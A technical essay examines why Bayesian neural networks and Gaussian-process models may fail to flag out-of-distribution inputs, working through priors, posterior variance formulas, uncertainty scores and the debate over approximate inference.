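# Why Bayesian neural networks can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs

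## Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes and out-of-distribution inputs

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training data update this distribution, and a prediction averages over the networks that remain plausible. The prediction is uncertain when those networks give different outputs for the same input. Many researchers use this uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are, roughly, inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a classifier of handwritten digits. They expect plausible networks to agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Whether this happens depends heavily on which functions the model gives high probability before training. This dependence is easy to see in Gaussian processes, a family of models for which Bayesian inference has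 exact formulas.

### From weights to functions

A neural network computes a function f(x; w) of an input x, where w stands for all the weights, often millions of numbers. The architecture (the layers, their widths, their connections and the nonlinear "activation function" that each unit applies) determines which function goes with which w. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of w. The Bayesian treatment starts from two distributions. The weight prior p(w) is the distribution over weights before any data. The likelihood p(y | f(x; w)) is the probability of a label y at input x, supposing that the network with weights w is correct. For a training set D of n input–label pairs, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

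p(w | D) ∝ p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ; w))

A setting of the weights gets a high posterior density if the prior density there is not too small and the observed labels are probable under it. To predict the label y* at a new input x*, the BNN averages the predictions of all settings in proportion to their posterior density:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | f(x*; w)) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one draws several networks from the posterior and averages their predictions. The standard deviation of their outputs at x*, written σ(f*), is the usual measure of posterior disagreement.

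Individual weights are hard to interpret, and predictions depend on the function the weights produce together. The architecture maps each weight vector w drawn from the weight prior to a function, so the architecture and weight prior together define a distribution over functions, called the function prior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) center their analysis on this prior in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*.

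A simple example shows that the weight prior and the architecture both affect the prior over functions. Suppose a network has one weight and one bias, f(x) = wx + b, with independent standard normal priors on w and b. Before any data, the variance of f(x) is 1 + x², so the prior is narrow near x = 0 and very wide far from it. Doubling the standard deviation of w changes the variance to 1 + 4x². If we instead keep the original weight prior but change the architecture to f(x) = cos(wx + b), the output stays between −1 and 1, so the prior variance cannot exceed 1 anywhere.

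### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x') specify it completely. The kernel gives the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x', so k(x, x) is the prior variance at x. The random straight line above is a GP with kernel k(x, x') = 1 + xx'.

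Suppose each training label equals the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Write X for the training inputs, y for the vector of their labels, K for the n × n matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and k(x*, X) for the row of kernel values between x* and each of them. Conditioning a joint Gaussian on some of its components leaves a Gaussian, so the posterior at x* is Gaussian too, with

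mean = k(x*, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ y

variance σ²(f*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*)

The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. The variance is the prior variance at x* minus a term that is large when the value at x* covaries strongly with the values at the training inputs. The labels y do not appear in the variance formula, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, the posterior variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels.

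Suppose the random line has a single training point at x = 0, with noise variance 0.01. The posterior variance at x* is then 1 + x*² − 1/1.01, which is about 0.01 at x* = 0 and about 9.01 at x* = 3. Changing the observed label from 0.2 to 100 changes the posterior mean but not these variances, even though a label of 100 would be extremely improbable under the prior.

The variance is not always independent of the labels. Practitioners usually tune the kernel's parameters and the noise level to the data, so the labels influence the variance indirectly. In classification, the likelihood is not Gaussian and the formulas above no longer apply. D'Angelo and Henning therefore treat some two-class problems as regression on labels of −1 and 1, which keeps the inference exact.

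The formulas are relevant to neural networks because a BNN's prior over functions approaches a GP as its layers become infinitely wide, provided the weight prior scales suitably with width.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels. For example, a blurred image may not contain enough information to determine its class. A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be an ordinary member of the training distribution, and every plausible network may give the two classes about equal probability. A detector that responds to any kind of uncertainty would wrongly flag this digit as out-of-distribution, whereas σ(f*) would stay low.

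The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modeling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the input features. D'Angelo and Henning point out that networks may still disagree outside the region where training inputs can occur, even with unlimited training data, because none of the data fall there. This uncertainty is not reducible in the ordinary sense, but they call it epistemic for lack of a better word.

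### Approximating the posterior and scoring a detector

Nobody can compute the integral over the posterior exactly for a neural network of realistic size, and many approximations that take little compute cover only a small neighborhood of weights around one good solution. Gillis and Trappenberg describe how such approximations underestimate epistemic uncertainty. If a detector built on one of them fails, the cause could be the approximation or the posterior itself. Determining which requires a method that approximates the posterior much more accurately.

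Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual choice. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, meaning that it generates a sequence of samples whose distribution converges to the posterior. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that such methods need only a function proportional to the posterior, so the intractable normalizing constant does not have to be computed. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its motion over the surface of the posterior density in small steps guided by the gradient. An accept-or-reject test at the end corrects for the error introduced by the finite steps.

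HMC requires an enormous amount of computation. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 specialized processors, and a single sample could take the equivalent of tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They also checked whether separate chains reached the same distribution, using a statistic that is close to 1 when they do. For a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the statistic was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights failed the check badly. This is good evidence that HMC captures the posterior's predictions better than it captures the weights. It is weaker evidence about predictions on OOD inputs, because Izmailov and colleagues computed the statistic on ordinary test images.

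The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, is among the approximations to the posterior that need the least computation. With a Gaussian weight prior, finding it amounts to minimizing the usual training loss plus a penalty on squared weights, which is close to ordinary regularized training. Because a MAP estimate gives only one network, it can't show how much predictions differ between networks drawn from the posterior.

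A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The method began as a non-Bayesian alternative, though some researchers now interpret it as a rough average over separate regions of high posterior density. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensembles' predictions differed noticeably from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but were closer to them than the predictions of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior.

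An OOD detector assigns each input a score and flags inputs whose score passes a threshold. The usual summary of its performance is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.537 for a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested on detecting dogs. The score was the distance between the classifier's internal features for an input and those for the training images. Because the AUROC averages over thresholds, it does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold used in practice. It also depends on which inputs the experimenter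 chose to count as OOD.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers use "out-of-distribution" only for entirely new classes, while others also use it for changes of style, context or domain.

The most direct definition uses the density of the training inputs, p(x). *AP-OOD* (2026), a work on language models, sets a threshold ε and counts an input as OOD if its density falls below ε. This definition is precise, but density can reflect irrelevant distinctions. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of how often each breed occurs would typically rate any dog about 100 times more OOD-like than any cat, which doesn't help someone detect other animals. Density also depends on the units and coordinates of the input, so the ranking of the same images can differ between two equally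 good encodings.

A stricter definition counts an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support of p(x), the region where training inputs can occur. An image of clothing given to a digit classifier would qualify. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this definition is problematic for images, which may occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A little camera noise would then be enough to move an ordinary photograph off the surface and make it OOD.

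Most work on image classifiers uses a third definition. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the mainstream task is to detect inputs from a class absent from training, also known as semantic shift. A typical benchmark trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tests it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, because the two datasets share no classes.

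Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct labels unchanged, should count as out-of-distribution. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats it separately from semantic shift. For a driving system, a bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data contained none, while nightfall is a covariate shift because the categories stay the same, though performance may drop. *COOkeD* (2025) classes covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a classifier ought to handle them. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps decline anything that departs from its training distribution. Li and colleagues see a conflict between this kind of detection and the design of image networks, whose predictions are meant to stay the same under many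 such changes and are therefore a poor signal that a change has occurred. The conflict seems real, so a low detection score on noisy or nighttime images is not automatically a defect.

The remaining definition relies on typicality. It was motivated by the finding that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher density to SVHN images of house numbers than to its own training images, even though its samples never look like house numbers. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed checking whether −log p(x) is close to its average value under p, which is the entropy of the distribution. An input can then be OOD because its density is too high or too low.

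A Gaussian in many dimensions shows how sharply these definitions can disagree. With 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the density is highest at the origin. But almost every random draw lies at a distance close to √3072, or about 55, from the origin, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the origin, enough to outweigh a density that is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher at the origin. The origin is therefore the most in-distribution point by the density definition and well inside the support, but clearly OOD by the typicality definition.

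Typicality does not settle the matter either. Li and colleagues note that the origin looks atypical because we measure distance. If we instead measure the average of the coordinates, which is near zero for random draws, the origin looks perfectly typical. D'Angelo and Henning object that typicality properly applies to sets of inputs, not single ones, although *SCOPED* (2025) applies it to individual inputs by calibrating a threshold on in-distribution data.

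D'Angelo and Henning count an input as OOD if it is improbable under p(x) or lies outside its support. They argue that a detector's theoretical justification can't be assessed without a fixed definition, but they don't claim that theirs is the only correct one. It fits the expectation at issue, that uncertainty is low where training inputs are common and high where they are not. From here on, "OOD" has this meaning unless a source uses another. This definition overlaps heavily with the unseen-class definition, since images of a class absent from training are usually improbable under p(x). However, an improbable image can still belong to a training class, as a very strange-looking cat does when the training classes include cats.

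## The argument that disagreement between plausible models reveals novel inputs

Researchers have expected uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs for about as long as practical Bayesian neural networks have existed. In 1992 David MacKay published a Bayesian framework that put error bars on the outputs of networks trained by backpropagation. The prior makes these error bars wide at first, and it seems natural that data should narrow them only near the training inputs. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) argues that many more functions are consistent with the observations farther from the data, so epistemic uncertainty should grow there.

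The expectation was still standard in 2026. Gillis and Trappenberg call BNNs the most principled framework for quantifying uncertainty, though they add that the choice of weight prior remains under-examined. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for uncertainty methods, describes an input from a distribution absent from training as the prototypical case of ignorance, and concludes that good estimates of epistemic uncertainty should be systematically higher on such inputs.

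Researchers cannot directly observe the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty, so they need a proxy for the quality of their estimates. According to Hofman and colleagues, the most common proxy is OOD detection. Papers that propose a new way to approximate the posterior often report results on an OOD benchmark. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe list six such papers from 2017 to 2020, including one co-written by Henning and Grewe, in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). They object that this practice creates a false impression that the exact posterior is a good detector. A high AUROC is evidence of a faithful approximation only if the exact posterior would also get one.

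The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. The model class is rich, so it contains many functions that fit the training data but differ elsewhere.
2. Networks drawn from the posterior agree on in-distribution inputs.
3. They disagree on OOD inputs.
4. The detector's score measures this disagreement.

Bayes' rule does not guarantee any of these. It comes closest to guaranteeing agreement in-distribution, since functions that miss the training labels lose posterior probability. In Gaussian process regression, the posterior variance at a training input can't exceed the noise variance s². But a detector also has to give low scores to new in-distribution inputs, so the functions must agree beyond the labeled points.

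### When the data single out one function

Henning and colleagues question this expectation with a thought experiment, which D'Angelo and Henning repeat. Suppose the model class contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The labels come from g, and the training inputs all lie in a bounded region. With enough data, we can commit to g, and no epistemic uncertainty remains inside or outside the training region.

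The arithmetic is simple if we add some details. Give g and h equal prior probability and let the labels have Gaussian noise of variance s². Each label at an input x raises the log of the posterior odds in favor of g by (g(x) − h(x))²/2s² on average. If the two functions differ by 1 at the training inputs and s = 1, twenty labels bring the log odds to about 10, which leaves h with a posterior probability q of about 1 in 22,000. The posterior disagreement at a test input is

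σ(f*) = |g(x*) − h(x*)| √(q(1 − q))

or about 0.007 times the gap between the functions. The same factor applies at every input, however far it lies from the data, and it goes to zero as labels accumulate.

Detection can also fail before the uncertainty vanishes. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, and under the formula this ranking depends only on the gap between g and h, not on where the training inputs lie. If g and h differ most inside the training region, the detector will rate training inputs as more novel than anything outside it.

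The same setup shows why an OOD benchmark is a poor test of an inference method. Let g(x) = 0 and h(x) = 1 + x², with noise-free labels, training inputs between −1 and 1, and OOD inputs beyond that range. A single label rules out h, so the exact posterior has σ(f*) = 0 everywhere and an AUROC of 0.5. A faulty approximation that learns nothing from the labels and leaves both functions at probability 1/2 has σ(f*) = (1 + x*²)/2. This is larger for every OOD input than for any training input, so its AUROC is 1.

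Even infinitely many plausible functions, rather than two, can agree more closely at a novel input than at the training inputs. This happens with the random line f(x) = wx + b, under the same priors and noise variance as before, when there are ten training inputs at −2 and ten at 2. The posterior variance at x* is then 1/2001 + x*²/8001, which is 0.0005 at x* = 0, in the middle of the gap between the clusters, and 0.0010 at the training inputs. A detector based on σ(f*) would therefore rate an input in the gap as more familiar than the training inputs. The variance does grow far out on either side, as is usually expected, but the labels on both sides fix the line's height in the middle.

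### Universal approximation and prior mass

One reply is that neural networks are much more flexible than lines. By the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. So for any continuous function that fits the training data, some networks closely match it near the data but differ from it farther away. This supports the premise that the model class is rich, at least for wide networks.

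The universal approximation theorem concerns which functions a network can represent, but σ(f*) depends on how probable those functions are, so networks drawn from the posterior need not disagree away from the data. In the terminology of *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020), the theorem is about a model's support, which is the range of datasets to which it gives non-zero probability, rather than its inductive biases, which are the relative prior probabilities of those datasets.

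A model can have very large support and still be nearly certain about novel inputs. Suppose h(x) is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, meaning that the covariance between h(x) and h(x') is exp(−(x − x')²/2). Wilson and Izmailov note that such a model can approximate any function. The model f(x) = e^(−x²/2) h(x) can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, because e^(−x²/2) is never zero and h only has to approximate the target divided by that factor. However, the prior standard deviation of f at x = 3 is e^(−4.5), or about 0.011, and in Gaussian process regression conditioning on data cannot raise it. With a single training point at x = 0 and noise variance 0.01, the posterior standard deviation of f at x = 0 is about 0.1. The model is therefore about nine times as uncertain at its training input as it is three units away.

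The argument that more functions are consistent with the data as we move away from it is incomplete because it leaves out the prior. Infinitely many functions pass near the training point and take very different values at x = 3, but the prior makes all of them so improbable that they contribute almost nothing to σ(f*).

A prior can also fail by spreading its probability too evenly. Wilson points out that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be "disastrous", because it would correspond to white noise, in which the values at different inputs are independent. If each value has prior variance 1, the posterior variance is also 1 at every input outside the training set, whether it lies between two training points or a thousand units away. Posterior samples disagree on OOD inputs, but they disagree just as much on new in-distribution inputs, so the AUROC is again 0.5.

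So detection needs a prior between these cases. The prior must correlate function values strongly enough that the training labels determine the predictions across the training distribution, but not so strongly that the labels also determine the predictions outside it.

### The dispute over whether standard priors are good enough

A public argument about the importance of the prior began around the end of 2019. Carles Gelada claimed on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Andrew Gordon Wilson posted a response to what he called "recent misunderstandings", and that response grew into *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. About a month after Gelada's original claim, Gelada and Buckman explained their criticism in a blog post. They accept that epistemic uncertainty is valuable, but argue that a BNN's uncertainty is only as good as its prior and that researchers had offered little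 evidence that their priors were good.

Neural networks have been found to fit arbitrary labels, so if inputs with wrong labels are added to a training set D, some setting of the weights fits all of the data. The resulting function is perfect on D and wrong on the added inputs. A prior is "generalization-agnostic" if it gives this bad function about the same probability as the true one. Both functions fit D perfectly, so they have the same likelihood, and under such a prior their posterior probabilities are also about equal. No amount of training data can then determine the label of an input outside the training set.

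Gelada and Buckman then suggest that ordinary Gaussian weight priors may be of this kind. Such priors give similar density to nearby weights, and training typically moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong, so good and bad solutions would have similar prior density. If BNNs do well in practice, that could be because their approximate posteriors are far from the true posterior. Gelada and Buckman describe this part of the post as pure speculation.

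Wilson and Izmailov answer the same argument without citing the post. They argue that the ability to fit random labels shows only that a model has large support, which is desirable, and that models other than neural networks have this ability too. They trained a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It fit the training labels perfectly and scored 10.4% on test images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same model scored 54.3%, so its ability to fit random labels did not prevent it from generalizing.

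They also looked at the marginal likelihood, the probability of a whole set of labels under the prior. It fell as they corrupted a larger fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a Bayesian version of a 20-layer network. This bears on Gelada and Buckman's argument quite directly. Let T be the correct labels for some further inputs and T' a corrupted set. By the definition of conditional probability,

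p(T | D) / p(T' | D) = p(D, T) / p(D, T')

since p(D) cancels. If the correct labels for the whole dataset have a higher marginal likelihood than the corrupted ones, then a posterior based on D favors the correct labels for the rest. The marginal likelihoods in these experiments are themselves approximations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result is hard to square with a prior that is indifferent between good and bad solutions.

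Comparing single solutions is also flawed. One bad setting of the weights may have the same prior density as one good setting, but predictions average over all settings, so they depend on the total probability of each group. Wilson makes this point in arguing that the structure of networks gives good solutions more total probability than bad ones on typical problems. As evidence about the prior, Wilson and Izmailov drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and compared its outputs on handwritten digits before any training. Outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than outputs for images of different digits.

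Wilson and Izmailov make the stronger case about generalization. But their evidence comes from ordinary images in the datasets, so it supports the premise that posterior samples agree in-distribution. It does not show that they disagree on OOD inputs. A prior that correlates two images of the digit 7 may also correlate a 7 with a photograph of a boot. If it does, labels for the digits will also reduce uncertainty about the boot. Gelada and Buckman's general point that trusting a BNN's uncertainty requires evidence about its prior therefore still applies to OOD detection.

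Later work still treats the prior as an open problem. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* notes that independent Gaussian priors with equal variances are the default, although it is unclear whether they match anyone's beliefs about the weights. It reports that the weights of convolutional networks trained in the usual way have strong spatial correlations, which the default prior lacks. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) lists designing suitable priors and likelihoods among the obstacles to fulfilling the promise of BNNs.

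### Scores that do and do not measure disagreement

Even if posterior samples disagree in the right places, a detector needs a score that picks this up. The common choice for a classifier is predictive entropy. It is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, and it is high whenever the average is spread over several classes. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give the standard way to split it into two parts. Write θ for the class probabilities from one posterior sample, θ̄ for their average over samples and S for entropy. Then

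S(θ̄) = E[S(θ)] + E[KL(θ ‖ θ̄)]

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, and it is zero exactly when all the samples give the same probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

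In a two-class problem, every model might give each class a probability of 0.5 on one input, while on another input half the models give the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The averaged prediction is 50/50 for both inputs, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit for both, and a detector based on it gives both inputs the same score. Their mutual information differs. On the first input, all the models predict the same ambiguity, so the mutual information is zero. On the second, the models' predictions are confident but contradictory. Each has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information.

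The standard deviation σ(f*) also separates these cases. In classification, f is usually the logit, the network's raw output before it becomes a probability. For two classes, the logit is the log odds of the first class. Using logits instead of probabilities can change the ranking considerably, as the last two rows of this table show. Each row has two equally weighted models, and entropies are in bits.

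| Probability of the first class under each model | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | σ(f*) of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 4.6 |
| 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.993 and 0.9999997 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 5 |

In the last row the logits are 5 and 15. The models differ a great deal in how strongly they favor the first class, but both are practically certain of it. This input is the most novel of the four by σ(f*), but its mutual information is barely higher than that of an input on which the models agree. Neither ranking is wrong in general, because mutual information measures disagreement about the label, while σ(f*) measures disagreement about the function, some of which makes no difference to the label. Hofman and colleagues also derive a score from zero-one loss, which counts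 only whether a predicted class is right or wrong. This score is zero whenever all the models favor the same class, so it would be zero for the last row. In their experiments, mutual information did best at OOD detection.

D'Angelo and Henning use σ(f*) throughout because they want a score that ambiguous labels can't raise. For regression with constant noise variance s², predictive entropy and σ(f*) rank all inputs in the same order, because the predictive variance is σ²(f*) + s² and s² is the same everywhere.

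A better score can only reveal disagreement that exists. If every network in the posterior gives a shoe a 0.99 probability of being the digit 2, the mutual information and σ(f*) are both zero, and the predictive entropy is only 0.08 bits. Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that uncertainty about the label is the wrong thing to measure.

### Whether approximate inference is to blame

Defenders of BNNs can concede that many of them detect OOD inputs poorly and blame the approximations. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* makes a closely related point about comparisons in general: methods that researchers call Bayesian often approximate the posterior's predictions less well than deep ensembles do. If so, the weak results of those methods are not evidence against Bayesian inference.

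The objection has experimental support. Wilson and Izmailov studied a regression problem with one input variable, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units each. The network was small enough for 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to closely approximate the exact Bayesian predictions, which were quite uncertain between clusters of training points. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks reproduced this uncertainty fairly well, but variational inference with an independent distribution for each weight was extremely overconfident between the clusters. This overconfidence came from the approximation, though someone who had tried only the variational method could have blamed the posterior.

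It is unclear how far this result applies to larger networks. Farquhar, Smith and Gal prove in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks with such independent weight distributions can produce distributions over functions similar to those of shallower networks with more complex weight distributions. The restriction may therefore matter less as depth increases, although training may not find a good approximation even when one exists.

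More accurate sampling seems to be the answer, but it is hard to know when sampling is accurate enough. In 2020 Wilson and Izmailov wrote that the posterior of a modern network is far too complex for any current sampler to cover reasonably. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at large scale the following year, but the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* argues that even their sampler did not cover the posterior properly. While such doubt is possible, a defender can attribute any poor detection result to regions of the posterior that the sampler missed. Good results are open to the same doubt, since a faulty approximation can detect OOD inputs better than the exact posterior.

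Exact calculations avoid the problem. In Gaussian process regression, the formula for σ(f*) involves no sampling, so low uncertainty on an OOD input must come from the prior, the noise level or the location of the training data. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) note how hard it is to verify that an approximate posterior is accurate. They prove that the exact posterior of a BNN, like its prior, converges to that of the corresponding Gaussian process as the network becomes wide.

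Wilson and Izmailov warn against treating infinite-width limits as replacements for real networks. The kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed in advance, whereas a finite network can learn from the data which inputs to treat as similar. If exact inference fails to detect OOD inputs in the infinite case, then correct Bayesian inference is not sufficient for OOD detection, but a given finite network may not fail in the same way. D'Angelo and Henning therefore study both kinds of network. They calculate σ(f*) exactly for infinitely wide networks, then run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite ones with the same architecture. Their problems have so few input dimensions that they can plot the uncertainty and compare it directly with the training data.

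## Why uncertainty follows the data under a squared-exponential kernel

Gaussian process regression with a squared-exponential kernel is the standard case in which posterior disagreement is low near the training data and high elsewhere. The kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ‖x − x'‖ is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values there are almost independent. D'Angelo and Henning tested this kernel in the plane with ℓ = 1 and noise variance 0.02. In one experiment, they drew 20 training inputs from two Gaussian clusters. In another, they drew 50 from two concentric rings, and σ(f*) was high both between the rings and in the empty center. Detectors still use this kind of uncertainty. *GP-Adapter*, for example, *GP-Adapter* (2026), fits separate Gaussian processes for each class and combines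 their predictive means and variances into an OOD score.

### The variance formula and density estimation

To see why the uncertainty behaves this way, write β(x*) = [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*), a vector with one entry per training point. The formula for the posterior variance becomes

σ²(f*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

The prior variance k(x*, x*) is 1 at every input, because every input is at distance zero from itself. A training point xᵢ far from x* hardly reduces the variance at x*, because k(x*, xᵢ) is close to zero.

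If there is only one training point, at distance d from x*, and ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.02, then the matrix K + s²I is the number 1.02, so the variance at x* is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.02.

| Distance from the training point | Prior covariance with its value | Posterior variance | σ(f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |

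The training point removes almost all the uncertainty at its own location and almost none three units away.

D'Angelo and Henning compare the sum to kernel density estimation, a way of estimating p(x) from a sample. It places a bump on each observation and averages the bumps, so the estimate is high where observations are crowded together. With Gaussian bumps of width h, the estimate at x* is proportional to

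(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x* − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Both sums add up Gaussian functions centered on the training points. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that, loosely speaking, the epistemic uncertainty is a constant minus p(x).

The comparison is exact in two extreme cases. In the first, the training points are many length scales apart, so K is nearly the identity matrix and the reduction at x* is approximately Σᵢ exp(−‖x* − xᵢ‖²/ℓ²)/(1 + s²). Up to a constant factor, this is a density estimate with bumps of width ℓ/√2, but it estimates p(x) poorly because it is near zero between the bumps. In the second, the noise is so strong that s² far exceeds every eigenvalue of K. The reduction is again proportional to a density estimate, but it is small everywhere. Most applications lie between these extremes, where the training points' contributions interact through the matrix inverse.

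### How the analogy breaks down

In a density estimate, every observation adds a non-negative amount, but the weights βᵢ can be negative. With training points at 0 and 1, a test point at 3, and the same length scale and noise as before, the weights are about −0.11 and 0.20. D'Angelo and Henning incorrectly state that the weights are non-negative, as did Henning and colleagues in the earlier workshop paper.

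The negative weight makes sense because the posterior mean, Σᵢ βᵢ yᵢ, uses the same weights. Raising the label at 0 while holding the label at 1 fixed makes the function appear to slope downward more steeply, so the prediction at 3 should fall. Negative weights are also common in larger datasets. Sollich and Williams, in *Understanding Gaussian Process Regression Using the Equivalent Kernel*, show that when training points are dense and evenly spread along a line, the weights approximately follow an oscillating curve, sin(z)/z, where z is proportional to the distance from x*. With ten training points per unit of length, ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.02, their approximation gives negative weights to points between about 0.83 and 1.66 units from x*.

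The total reduction in variance is still never negative, because it equals k(x*, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*) and K + s²I is positive definite. Adding a training point also cannot raise the variance anywhere. In the example, the point at 1 alone reduces the variance at 3 by 0.018, and adding the point at 0 increases the reduction to 0.025, even though the point at 0 has a negative weight.

The description "a constant minus p(x)" also misstates how the variance depends on density, because a density can grow without limit, but the data can't reduce the variance by more than its prior value. Sollich and Williams find that in densely sampled regions, the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the density of training points, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the density from ten points per unit to twenty lowers the variance from about 0.0024 to 0.0013, while the reduction barely changes, from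 0.9976 to 0.9987. This error would not affect the AUROC if denser regions always had lower variance.

But a denser region can also have a higher variance. Suppose one test input lies at distance 1 from ten coincident training points, and another lies halfway between two single training points, at distance 1 from each. A density estimate is five times as high at the first input as at the second. Yet the posterior variance is 0.63 at the first and 0.36 at the second, so ranking by variance makes the input in the denser region the more novel one. With one label instead of ten, the variance at the first input would be 0.64, because the nine extra labels mostly average out noise at their own location and add little information about the function one unit away. Sollich and Williams describe the same effect for two nearly coincident points without noise, where the Gaussian process halves the weight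 of each because the second adds no information.

A rigorous link to density does exist for some other kernels. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, study leverage scores, which measure how much an observation influences the fitted function. When we compute the score at x* from n training points with regularization λ = s²/n, the posterior variance is exactly λ times the score. For the Matérn kernels, a common family whose functions are rougher than those of the squared-exponential kernel, they prove that the score computed from the true density is proportional, as λ goes to zero, to

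p(x)^(−2ν/(2ν + d))

wherever p is positive and continuous. Here d is the number of input dimensions, and ν is larger for smoother functions. So inputs with lower density have higher scores, as the density analogy suggests. However, the theorem uses p(x) itself, and the paper's guarantee for finite samples requires λ to shrink much more slowly than s²/n. It therefore does not directly cover ordinary Gaussian process regression.

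The theorem does not cover the squared-exponential kernel, and Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that the result fails for it. They simulated a piecewise-constant density. With Matérn kernels, a jump in the density affected the score only in its immediate neighborhood, but with the squared-exponential kernel the effects extended farther, so the score at an input also depended on the density elsewhere. The exact local relationship therefore probably does not hold for the kernel that D'Angelo and Henning use to explain the density analogy.

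### Distance to the training data

The reliable part of the explanation concerns distance. Let r be the distance from x* to the nearest training point. Since adding training points can't raise the variance, the single-point formula gives an upper bound. A lower bound follows because no eigenvalue of K + s²I is smaller than s²:

1 − n exp(−r²/ℓ²)/s² ≤ σ²(f*) ≤ 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)/(1 + s²)

With 1,000 training points and s² = 0.02, any input more than four length scales from every training point has a variance above 0.99, however the training points are arranged. *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives a condition of this kind for its detector, based on the distance to the nearest training point. Such a condition ensures that the detector flags remote inputs, but not that it accepts new in-distribution inputs, which may also be some distance from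 the nearest training point.

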